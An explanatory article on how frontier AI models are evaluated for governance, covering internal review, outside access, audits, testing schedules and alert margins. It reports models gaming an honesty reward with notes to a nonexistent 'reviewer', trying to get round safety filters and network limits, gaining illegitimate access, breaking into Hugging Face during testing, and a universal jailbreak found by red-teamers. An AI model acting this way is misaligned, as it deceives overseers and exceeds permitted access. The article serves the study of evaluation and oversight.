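# Model evaluations in AI governance: internal review, external access and third-party audits

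## What model evaluations are and who carries them out

A model evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI evaluate their frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) and use the results in deciding whether to release a model and with what protections. Many evaluations measure ordinary usefulness, such as skill at programming. The evaluations that matter most for governance concern severe harm. They assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and whether it might work against its developer's intentions when it has the chance.

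Three groups of people do the testing. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model and decides on its release and use, tests with its own staff. Outside researchers test when the developer gives them access. Independent auditors test, or check other people's tests, in order to deliver a judgement. The shares are very unequal. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July, the company states that it ran the majority of the evaluations in-house. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of one model.)

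### What is under test

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during a training run, when the model learns from data. The developer saves copies during the run, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Checkpoints can behave differently from one another, so an evaluation score applies to the checkpoint tested and only roughly to others with the same brand name. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study its inner workings or retrain it. Unless the developer publishes the weights, outsiders use the model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers.

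Older tests asked a model a question and graded the reply. Current models use tools to work through long tasks, which requires a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests on simulated computer networks in which GPT-5.5 did better when the harness kept the relevant parts of a long run available to it. Performance also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model can use. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, raised the limit in one of these network tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. The effort to draw out a model's strongest performance is called elicitation, and a tester who puts too little effort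 into it gets a score that understates what the model can do.

Evaluation results also depend on safeguards, which are the filters, monitors, refusals and access limits meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, where those safeguards are looser. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It tests the Mythos configuration to learn what the model can do, and Fable to learn what the public will encounter. For some tests it also prepares a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. A claim that a model was tested is therefore incomplete unless it specifies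 the checkpoint, the harness and the safeguards.

### Capability tests and alignment tests

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides the tests that bear on severe harm into two categories. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model is able to do something that could cause such harm. Alignment evaluations test whether the model tends to behave as its developer intends, including when it could do harm. For example, skill at constructing a believable lie and keeping track of what to withhold is a capability, and the paper lists deception as one of nine dangerous capabilities, along with cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. Whether the model actually lies to people is a question for alignment evaluations.

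One example of a capability test is the set of virology questions that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote the test, which is multiple-choice and includes images. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that level as notable. Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic ran its biological tests on several checkpoints and on the helpful-only version, and reported the highest score from each test to estimate the upper limit of the model's capability. A good score on multiple-choice questions does not establish that a model could help produce a working pathogen. Anthropic also gave the model two longer tasks on the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on these, above the 0.80 threshold for notable capability.

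In one alignment test, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's honesty under pressure. It gave the model standing instructions to assert something false and checked whether it complied. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted tests for more serious behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, seeking power or colluding with other AI systems.

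Alignment is harder to establish than capability, because one convincing success proves that a model has a capability, while evidence of alignment requires good behaviour across a wide range of settings, including ones nobody thought to build. In the 2023 paper's example, a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is little evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent it. The paper therefore suggests a cautious rule of thumb, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Before releasing such a model, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment.

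Safeguards need separate tests, usually red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the protections. OpenAI reports that experts from the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that drew forbidden hacking content from the model across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied for the exercise. That result concerns the model's safeguards, while a virology score from a helpful-only version concerns its underlying capabilities, so neither can substitute for the other.

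### From a score to a judgement about risk

OpenAI's glossary uses "evaluation" for a single test or measurement, and "assessment" for the broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. That evidence may include documents and interviews as well as test scores. People in the field often use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction is worth keeping because developers base their important decisions on assessments.

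The standard for judging a model usually comes from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds, or levels that trigger action, for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to make a novel weapon. No test directly measures whether a model has reached either threshold. Anthropic says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model reaches CB-1, and it treats its recent models as though they do.

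Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 shows how far the final judgement can differ from the test scores. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker of the two for CB-2 purposes and did not cross the threshold. Its main example was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design campaign by itself and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs after it dropped part of the goal, and the other produced nothing and went silent for its last eight hours. The experiment may well be a better guide to real usefulness than the tests, since it is closer to actual laboratory planning than a quiz is. But it consisted of only three runs, and both Opus runs used an early checkpoint. Anthropic's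 staff had to decide how much weight to give the scores and the experiment.

Developers sometimes change their judgement of risk without any new test score. Between July and August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Developers explain such ratings in a risk report, a written argument about how much risk their models and practices pose. A system card deals with one release, while an Anthropic risk report covers all the company's models at the time. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims leading to an overall assessment, so readers who disagree with the assessment can look for the claim they think is wrong. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have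 strong covert capabilities.

### The 2023 scheme: three sources, four uses

The usual account of who evaluates models, and for what purpose, comes from the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics and people from independent institutes. They named three sources of evaluations.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper, describes three ways to evaluate models. Internal model evaluation is the developer's own testing. The paper presents this as having no substitute, since internal researchers know the model's design and have deeper access than an API allows. It adds that a developer could set up a safety evaluation team that is separate from the people who build the models and reports directly to the company's leaders. External research access means that the developer lets outside researchers use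 the model, probably through an API, either to explore or to check a specific property. In an external model audit, an independent auditor evaluates a model to provide a judgement, or an input to one, about whether it is safe to deploy the model or train a new one. The paper cites 2020 work on internal auditing by Raji and colleagues for the separate internal team, and several sources for the external audit, including a 2023 paper on auditing language models by Mökander and colleagues.

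In the paper's scheme, results from internal review, external access and third-party audits feed into risk assessments, which inform or bind four kinds of decision. The first is responsible training, in which the developer tests earlier and smaller models for warning signs and delays or pauses a training run if the signs are bad enough. The second is responsible deployment, which covers whether to release the model and with what guardrails. This also covers internal use, because a coding assistant able to insert subtle flaws into software can do damage before any customer uses it. The third is transparency, in which the developer reports results and risk assessments to other developers, regulators, researchers or the public. The fourth is appropriate security, which means protection in proportion to what the tests find, against possible threats that include insiders, hackers and the model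 itself.

Some uses of model evaluations are now routine. Developers report the results in system cards, and Anthropic applies both deployment and security measures to models it places at its CB-1 level: real-time filters, a bounty programme for people who find flaws in the safeguards, and controls against theft of the weights. External auditing has grown more slowly. A 2023 paper described the supply of model auditors as under-developed and recommended that policymakers make external audits mandatory for highly capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has since described the field of third-party assessment for frontier models as "relatively nascent".

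### Three questions that tell the groups apart

Labels such as "external", "independent" and "third-party" cover very different arrangements. These are easier to tell apart by asking who employs the tester, who chooses what to test, and whether the tester reports a finding ("the model did this under these conditions") or a judgement ("this claim holds").

| | Who employs the tester? | Who chooses what to test? | What is the product? |
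|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The developer | The developer | Findings, plus the developer's own judgement of risk |
| External access | A university, institute, government body or nobody | The researcher, within the access granted | Findings |
| Third-party audit | An independent body | The auditor, guided by a stated claim or standard | A judgement |

The same organisation can do different kinds of evaluation work at different times. When METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had external access to the model through an API for ten business days. It ran five tasks and reported its findings, but stated that it did not mean to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined Anthropic's written argument that two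 earlier models posed a very low risk of sabotage. That review was much closer to an auditor's work because it assessed a claim made by another organisation.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors may check the developer's own methods, apply methods of their own, or build tests for a developer that lacks the expertise or the staff. They are free to choose how to test only when they apply their own methods. Results published by an outside assessor can also rest on measurements the developer made. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and supplemented this with a few tests of its own.

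Some evaluators are hard to classify, such as a biosecurity specialist who is paid by a developer to attack a model's safeguards before release and signs a confidentiality agreement. Such people are common. OpenAI (2025) describes its Red Teaming Network as a community of outside experts that includes individual specialists, research institutions and civil society organisations.

Red teaming by an outside specialist paid by the developer can count as internal review or external access, depending on who chooses the targets. It is not an audit, even if the developer announces it as one, because the specialist reports which attacks succeeded and is not asked to judge whether the model is safe. If the developer supplies a list of safeguards and forbidden topics to test, the specialist is in effect extra capacity for internal review. If the specialist decides where to probe, the work belongs with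 external access, which is where Shevlane and colleagues put red teaming by outside researchers. Researchers who propose their own projects, such as those whom OpenAI invited to apply in *Early access for safety testing*, fit that category more easily.

The confidentiality agreement doesn't change that classification, but it greatly affects what others can learn. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI printed excerpts from its contracts with third-party assessors, whom it lists separately from red-teamers. OpenAI offers all of them payment that doesn't depend on the results, and some decline it. Under the printed terms, anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor must submit any publication for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, though the contract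 language is broader than that. Several assessors have published critical detail, or at least full reports of their own, through this process.

Its examples are reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on the earlier model o1. Readers of a published report cannot tell what, if anything, the review removed.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, cites 2022 research which found that many "external" assessments were hybrids, in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of what developers disclose, gave a developer the point for third-party risk evaluation only if the evaluator was significantly or fully independent, the results were public, and the developer's own materials referred to them, so a private report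 would not earn the point however good the testing was.

A developer can influence an evaluator's report even when the evaluator is unpaid. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

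## When in a model's development evaluations take place

A frontier model exists for weeks or months before the public can use it. Its developer plans the model, trains it, uses it internally and then releases it, often to a small group first. An evaluation can only affect decisions that haven't been made yet, so earlier results are more useful. But early tests are also the least reliable, because they measure an unfinished model or a different one.

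### Before and during training

Before training a model, developers can test only earlier and smaller models, which Shevlane and colleagues want them to check for warning signs. Developers forecast the planned model's score from how these models' scores change with scale. If the forecast is worrying, they can still study where the problem comes from, change the data or the training method, train a smaller model, or not train at all.

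Forecasts are limited because new models often have abilities their developers did not foresee. Developers do most of the forecasting themselves, since outsiders seldom know what a company plans to train. Outsiders can contribute by testing the company's earlier models. Shevlane and colleagues imagined a mature system in which an auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run.

Skipping this step is risky because training is hard to reverse. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that a developer can end the risk from public or internal use by taking a model off its API or stopping its staff from using it. But once the weights exist, thieves can take them even if nobody trains the model any further. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest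 planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success) on hold to gather more evidence by training and evaluating models at a smaller scale.

Once a run has started, the developer can test checkpoints and pause the run if the results are bad. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff do this at the end of a run of post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a raw model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They compare checkpoints with the last version that had a full assessment, using the model's size, its general benchmark scores and sometimes a light version of the dangerous capability tests. Outsiders can take part only if the developer invites them, because the checkpoints stay on its own computers.

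A result at this stage can change how training continues, whereas a test just before launch comes after training is over. In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model, and concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

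These pauses are expensive, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security work. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to plan for them by lining up other projects for the idle computers and not promising customers or investors a release date.

### Before internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes how a developer's employees test and use a new model for weeks or months before a possible release. The paper gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking-related abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

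By this point the model can do real work, so the developer can test whether it would sabotage research or evade monitoring if it had access to the company's code, which are the risks that matter most in internal use. Internal use also provides evidence that question-and-answer tests cannot. Google DeepMind may judge how far its models speed up AI research by looking at its own rate of progress as well as test scores, because it reasons that no outside group is likely to try harder than Google to use the models for that purpose.

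When a company evaluates a model for internal use, the results can still change how many employees and AI agents use it, what systems they can reach with it, and how closely the company monitors it. Internal staff do nearly all of this testing, but outsiders can take part. In early 2026, for example, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Waiting for the tests means losing weeks of help from the company's best model, but if the company starts using it sooner, the first problems could occur in its own systems.

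Current safety frameworks cover internal use unevenly. Google DeepMind requires approval for "high-risk" internal use once a model reaches certain levels of research ability or stealth, but does not require safeguards against misuse for internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with "High" hacking ability, the level below "Critical". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed in public. Employees may already be using the model by then, in which case the analysis can only affect whether they continue.

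### Before, during and after public release

The fullest round of testing comes before public release, when the model is nearly finished and its safeguards are in place. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test both with and without the safeguards, and reports that most companies published results for only one of the two. Internal teams, external researchers and third-party auditors can all take part. At this stage the developer can still cancel the release, limit who gets the model, or strengthen the filters.

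OpenAI starts with automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains that some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has one. OpenAI therefore also considers evidence from expert red teaming, consultations and third-party evaluations, which are slower. A tight launch schedule leaves less time for this slower work. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing improved models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing were straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a minimum duration for testing before release, including a minimum period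 for outsiders to work with the model.

In a staged release, the developer begins with a few trusted users and widens access as evidence of safety builds up. Early users encounter situations that testers didn't design, and outside researchers can work alongside them. The developer can stop widening access or narrow it as long as the model runs on its own servers. It loses that option if it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall other people's copies. Going slowly also has a safety drawback. OpenAI wants strong hacking models to reach defenders so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them, and delay leaves defenders without that help.

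Evaluation continues after release because users find new applications and ways of prompting, and the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may eventually get from a model. For some risks, such as influence operations, it thinks monitoring after release often protects better than testing beforehand. Outsiders can test a public model without permission, and METR has evaluated several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. The findings can lead a developer to tighten safeguards or withdraw the model, but people may already have suffered the harm that prompted the test.

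### The argument that testing before release comes too late

In January 2025, METR argued against relying on pre-release tests, which were then the main focus of many safety frameworks and outside evaluators, including METR itself.

1. Testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their users. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and put medical devices through clinical trials.
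2. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, while the developer is only storing it or using it in-house. Thieves could steal the weights. Employees could misuse the model. The model itself could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, and it could do this even during training.
3. A test that takes place after the weights exist and internal use has begun cannot prevent harm that has already come about in these ways.
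4. A developer that tests only before release, and treats unreleased models as safe, therefore leaves serious risks uncovered.

METR called testing before release likely necessary but not sufficient. It also asked companies to forecast capabilities, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest, secure model weights before building stronger models, and monitor what their models do in-house. It wanted companies to publish how they make these decisions, arguing that the public has a right to know about the risks it bears.

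The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which companies do not fully accept. Google DeepMind currently holds that background checks, access restrictions and similar baseline controls deal effectively with misuse by insiders at the capability levels it tracks. The danger from the model itself was mostly a prediction in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios reported that they did so autonomously during safety testing.

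That incident is strong evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. It is weaker evidence that earlier testing would help, because the models did the damage while they were being tested. A dangerous capability evaluation gives a model the tools and instructions to attempt something dangerous, so the developer needs containment and monitoring in place before running one, or testing earlier will just make the same risk arise earlier.

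The most practical objection to frequent testing is the computing power it takes. OpenAI requires a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools on its stronger models, and this system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Frequent testing can also make each test worse. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that the extra days improved elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. These are good reasons not to run every test at every stage, but they are weaker reasons against running less demanding tests often and more demanding ones when the first tests show a change, which is roughly what Google DeepMind does.

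A second objection is that letting more people test a model before release increases the risk of theft, and METR grants that secrecy offers some protection. Attackers have targeted METR itself, which disclosed in August 2026 that they had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. To reduce this risk, OpenAI has recommended security controls to the outside testers who run its riskier evaluations. The objection applies to outside access and does not excuse a developer from testing early with its own staff.

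Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop anyway, but nobody has tried a pause of many months under competition.

Internal use makes the speed objection a less convincing defence of testing only before release. A company that uses a new model in its own research benefits long before launch. Delaying the launch postpones revenue and customers' access, but the company's research can still benefit from the model, whereas delaying internal use slows that research. Companies are therefore likely to face strong commercial pressure to skip tests before internal use, when outsiders can see least, and the existing tests before release do not reduce that pressure.

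### What triggers a new assessment

Developers also need a rule for when to test again. The simplest rule is to assess each new model. Anyone can see whether the company followed it, but it misses upgrades that do not get a new name and can miss models that are never released. Testing on fixed dates covers both, but it leads to rushed work near the deadline and misses sudden jumps in capability between dates. A company can instead reassess after a material change or an incident, which focuses effort where the risk has changed. However, someone must decide whether a change is material, and an incident prompts testing only after something has gone wrong.

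Anthropic and Google DeepMind once defined material change numerically, though both have since moved to other rules. In October 2024 Anthropic switched to a new assessment for every fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. In its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. It defined effective compute as a single measure combining a model's size, data, computing power and algorithmic progress, and estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies cover how often to evaluate. The three largest Western developers of frontier models now combine the triggers in different ways.

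| | New model | Calendar | Material change or incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card with each release; a risk analysis if a public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risk |
| Google DeepMind | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, with an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers | Periodic reassessment of misalignment risk once a model reaches a set level of stealth and situational awareness | Full assessment of a later version if its new abilities could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable; incidents can lead to an updated assessment |
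| OpenAI | Capability tests for each release the framework covers | Periodic deeper studies to check the automated tests | Monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents feed into risk assessments |

Anthropic gives its schedule in months, while the other two companies write only "periodic" or "periodically". But Anthropic's schedule applies to its reports on the whole company, and a report every six months does not guarantee that any particular checkpoint in between is tested. The triggers for material change all depend on the developer's judgement of what is significant. For instance, if Anthropic is slow to conclude that an internal model is riskier, its 30-day deadline moves back.

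OpenAI is likely to change its arrangements soonest. After the Hugging Face breach and the Astra results, OpenAI said it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* to cover training and deployment together, and that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### How far apart the tests can be

An invented example shows why the interval between tests matters. Suppose a model scores 41 on a test of a dangerous capability. The score rises by 8 points each time the developer doubles the training compute, and the developer's threshold for stronger protections is 60.

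| Training compute, relative to the start | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 41 | 49 | 57 | 65 | 73 |

The model needs 19 more points to reach the threshold. At 8 points per doubling, that takes 19 ÷ 8 = 2.375 doublings, or about 5.2 times the starting compute. A developer that tests at every doubling measures scores of 49, 57 and 65, so it discovers the crossing at 8 times the starting compute, when the model is 5 points over. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase measures 57 and then 73, so it discovers the crossing at 16 times the starting compute, when the model is 13 points over. At 4 times the starting compute, both developers measured 57 and could truthfully report that the model was below the threshold.

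The overshoot could have been larger, because a model that scores just under 60 at one test can gain almost 8 points before the next if the developer tests at every doubling, and almost 16 if it tests at every fourfold increase. To avoid any overshoot, the developer has to act at an alert level that is below the threshold by at least as many points as the model can gain between tests. The alert level is then 60 − 8 = 52 for tests at every doubling and 60 − 16 = 44 for tests at every fourfold increase. In the example, the score of 57 is above both alert levels, so the developer can stop while the model is still 3 points below the threshold. Testing less often costs less, but the developer then has to stop at scores that would be no cause for concern if it tested more often.

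In practice, margins have to be wider than this. If poor elicitation lowers the measured score by 5 points, a model that scores 51 has a true score of 56. It doesn't trigger the alert at 52, and its true score reaches 64 by the next doubling. Lowering the alert by 5 points, to 47, corrects for this error. The margin also has to allow for the time the developer needs to build the protections, and for post-training or a better harness, which can raise the score without extra training compute.

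Google DeepMind builds in such a margin with "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may test more often if models improve faster than the margin allows for. An alert does not always lead to new protections. If the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, its response can include changing the alert threshold.

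Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold margin in scale. In the invented example, that margin would be about 21 points and the alert would be set at 39. The model would have triggered it before the first doubling. Anthropic found that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish it. It dropped the figure in October 2024. OpenAI has sometimes, as a different precaution, treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. This avoids the need to predict how fast the score will rise, but it gives the developer little time to prepare, because the model may already have the capability.

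## Internal review by the developer's own staff

Internal review produces most of the evidence about an unreleased model, and outsiders who examine the model later often have to start from that evidence. Staff usually measure what the model can do, compare the results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework, assess whether the safeguards are strong enough, and then pass the case to whoever decides.

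### Claude Opus 5, from test to release

Anthropic draws on four kinds of evidence about a new model's capabilities: automated tests, uplift trials (experiments on how much better people do at a task with the model's help), red teaming by outside experts, and assessments by other organisations. For the chemical and biological risks of Claude Opus 5, it used only automated tests. It ran five kinds of test and, for each, set the level of performance it would call notable.

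| Test | Level that counts as notable | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a dangerous virus | Score above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | Human experts' average, 0.221 | 0.59 |
| Getting DNA orders past the screening that suppliers use | Workable designs for all 10 target pathogens on at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people; a second level is the best person's score | Above the first level on both parts |
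| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model used naively | Above the level |

The last two tests come from a partner company, Dyno Therapeutics, and use unpublished data, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. In the RNA test, the model receives sequences with experimental scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Opus 5 had a GPU, up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, and it made eight attempts.

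Anthropic describes both Dyno tests as early indicators and says that passing them is necessary but not sufficient for the capability it worries about. A model that fails them probably can't design a novel weapon, but Opus 5 passed, so the tests could no longer rule out the danger.

In the second step, Anthropic treated Opus 5, like its other recent models, as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. It concluded that Opus 5 fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, based on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger because of the protein-design experiment and because its staff had seen Opus 5 lose hours to checking its own work.

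Anthropic's reason for skipping expert red teaming and uplift trials was somewhat circular. It judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, but the two models had scored about the same on the automated tests, and the skipped methods were probably the ones best able to separate them. Skipping them is reasonable for a minor upgrade, since expert trials are slow and a company that ran them for every release would probably run them badly. It is harder to justify when the automated tests can't distinguish the new model from the company's strongest one.

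The comparison also affected the third step, the choice of safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of biological protection as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had an expanded set of protections, which Anthropic also chose for Opus 5.5 in September. For hacking, staff ran five capability tests on Opus 5 alongside network tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding software flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic therefore reused Fable 5's cyber safeguards, with one exception that lets any user search source code for flaws. The filters still block searching compiled programs for flaws, which is more often useful to attackers.

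Anthropic described its decision procedure in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Subject specialists write up their findings, other staff comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. That determination covers how the new model changes the company's published risk analysis, which is narrower than a decision to release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. A company can apparently complete every step of its framework and still need to decide on release on other grounds.

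### What only staff can see

Employees can monitor a model during training. In February 2026, during the reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behavior. An outside tester with only the finished model might have spotted the notes, but could not have traced their source or undone them.

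Staff also control the first use of a model. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use an early version widely, the first time it had held such a review. Once employees are using a model, the company has logs of real work as well as test results. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That rate is low, but 0.01% of a million responses a day would be 100 a day.

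Staff may have the records they need and still not review them properly. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in production for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could collect by cheating. The company later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

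### Builders, evaluators and auditors

People often lump three jobs together as "internal review", and those dismissed warnings illustrate how the jobs differ. The team that builds the model repairs the faulty environment. A safety evaluation team tests whether the model has learned to cheat from it. An internal auditor samples the dismissed warnings, checks whether the reviewers had good reasons for dismissing them, and tells the board if they did not.

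The people who build a model know it best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a separate evaluation team that would report to the company's leaders. This would avoid part of the conflict of interest, but those leaders also have to think about revenue. Internal audit, which is standard in banks and listed companies, reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how this could work at a frontier developer in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

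The auditors Gomez and colleagues propose would work at three levels. Model audits would check whether dangerous capability evaluations reflect the model's real behaviour and whether filters hold up under attack. Audits of the surrounding systems would check access controls, monitoring and the protection of the weights. Governance audits would check whether release gates, escalation routes and board oversight work in practice. Model audits give the most direct information about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings stay valid longer, but a well-run committee can still approve a release on the basis of a bad test. Gomez and colleagues see most value in combining the levels.

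They also favour employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. The executive can handle secret material, and the specialists add skill and some independence. Timing is harder to settle because major models come out roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues, so about three would be released between annual audits. They therefore suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies, with rapid reviews in between.

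This proposal rests on auditing standards and experience in other industries. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in late 2025 that existing checks on AI developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for such checks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who does the work. An audit function would have the best chance of catching failures like the dismissed warnings, which no test of the finished model would reveal. It would help much less when a board doesn't want to overrule a founder, a difficulty Schuett raised in a 2024 paper on internal audit at AI companies.

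### Results with and without safeguards

A developer needs to test a model both with its safeguards on and with them off. Suppose a model completes 2 of 100 harmful tasks with its safeguards on. If it completes 4 with them off, the model is barely capable of the harm and the safeguards matter little. If it completes 80, nearly all the safety comes from the safeguards, and the developer needs to know how well they resist determined attackers and whether anyone could steal the weights. Testing only with safeguards on can't distinguish these cases, and testing only with them off doesn't show how the model behaves in the product ordinary users get.

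Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 refused enough harmful requests to lower its results in red teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests on known biological weapons. Staff therefore took several of the reported scores from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The drawback is that these scores come from a different checkpoint than the one on sale.

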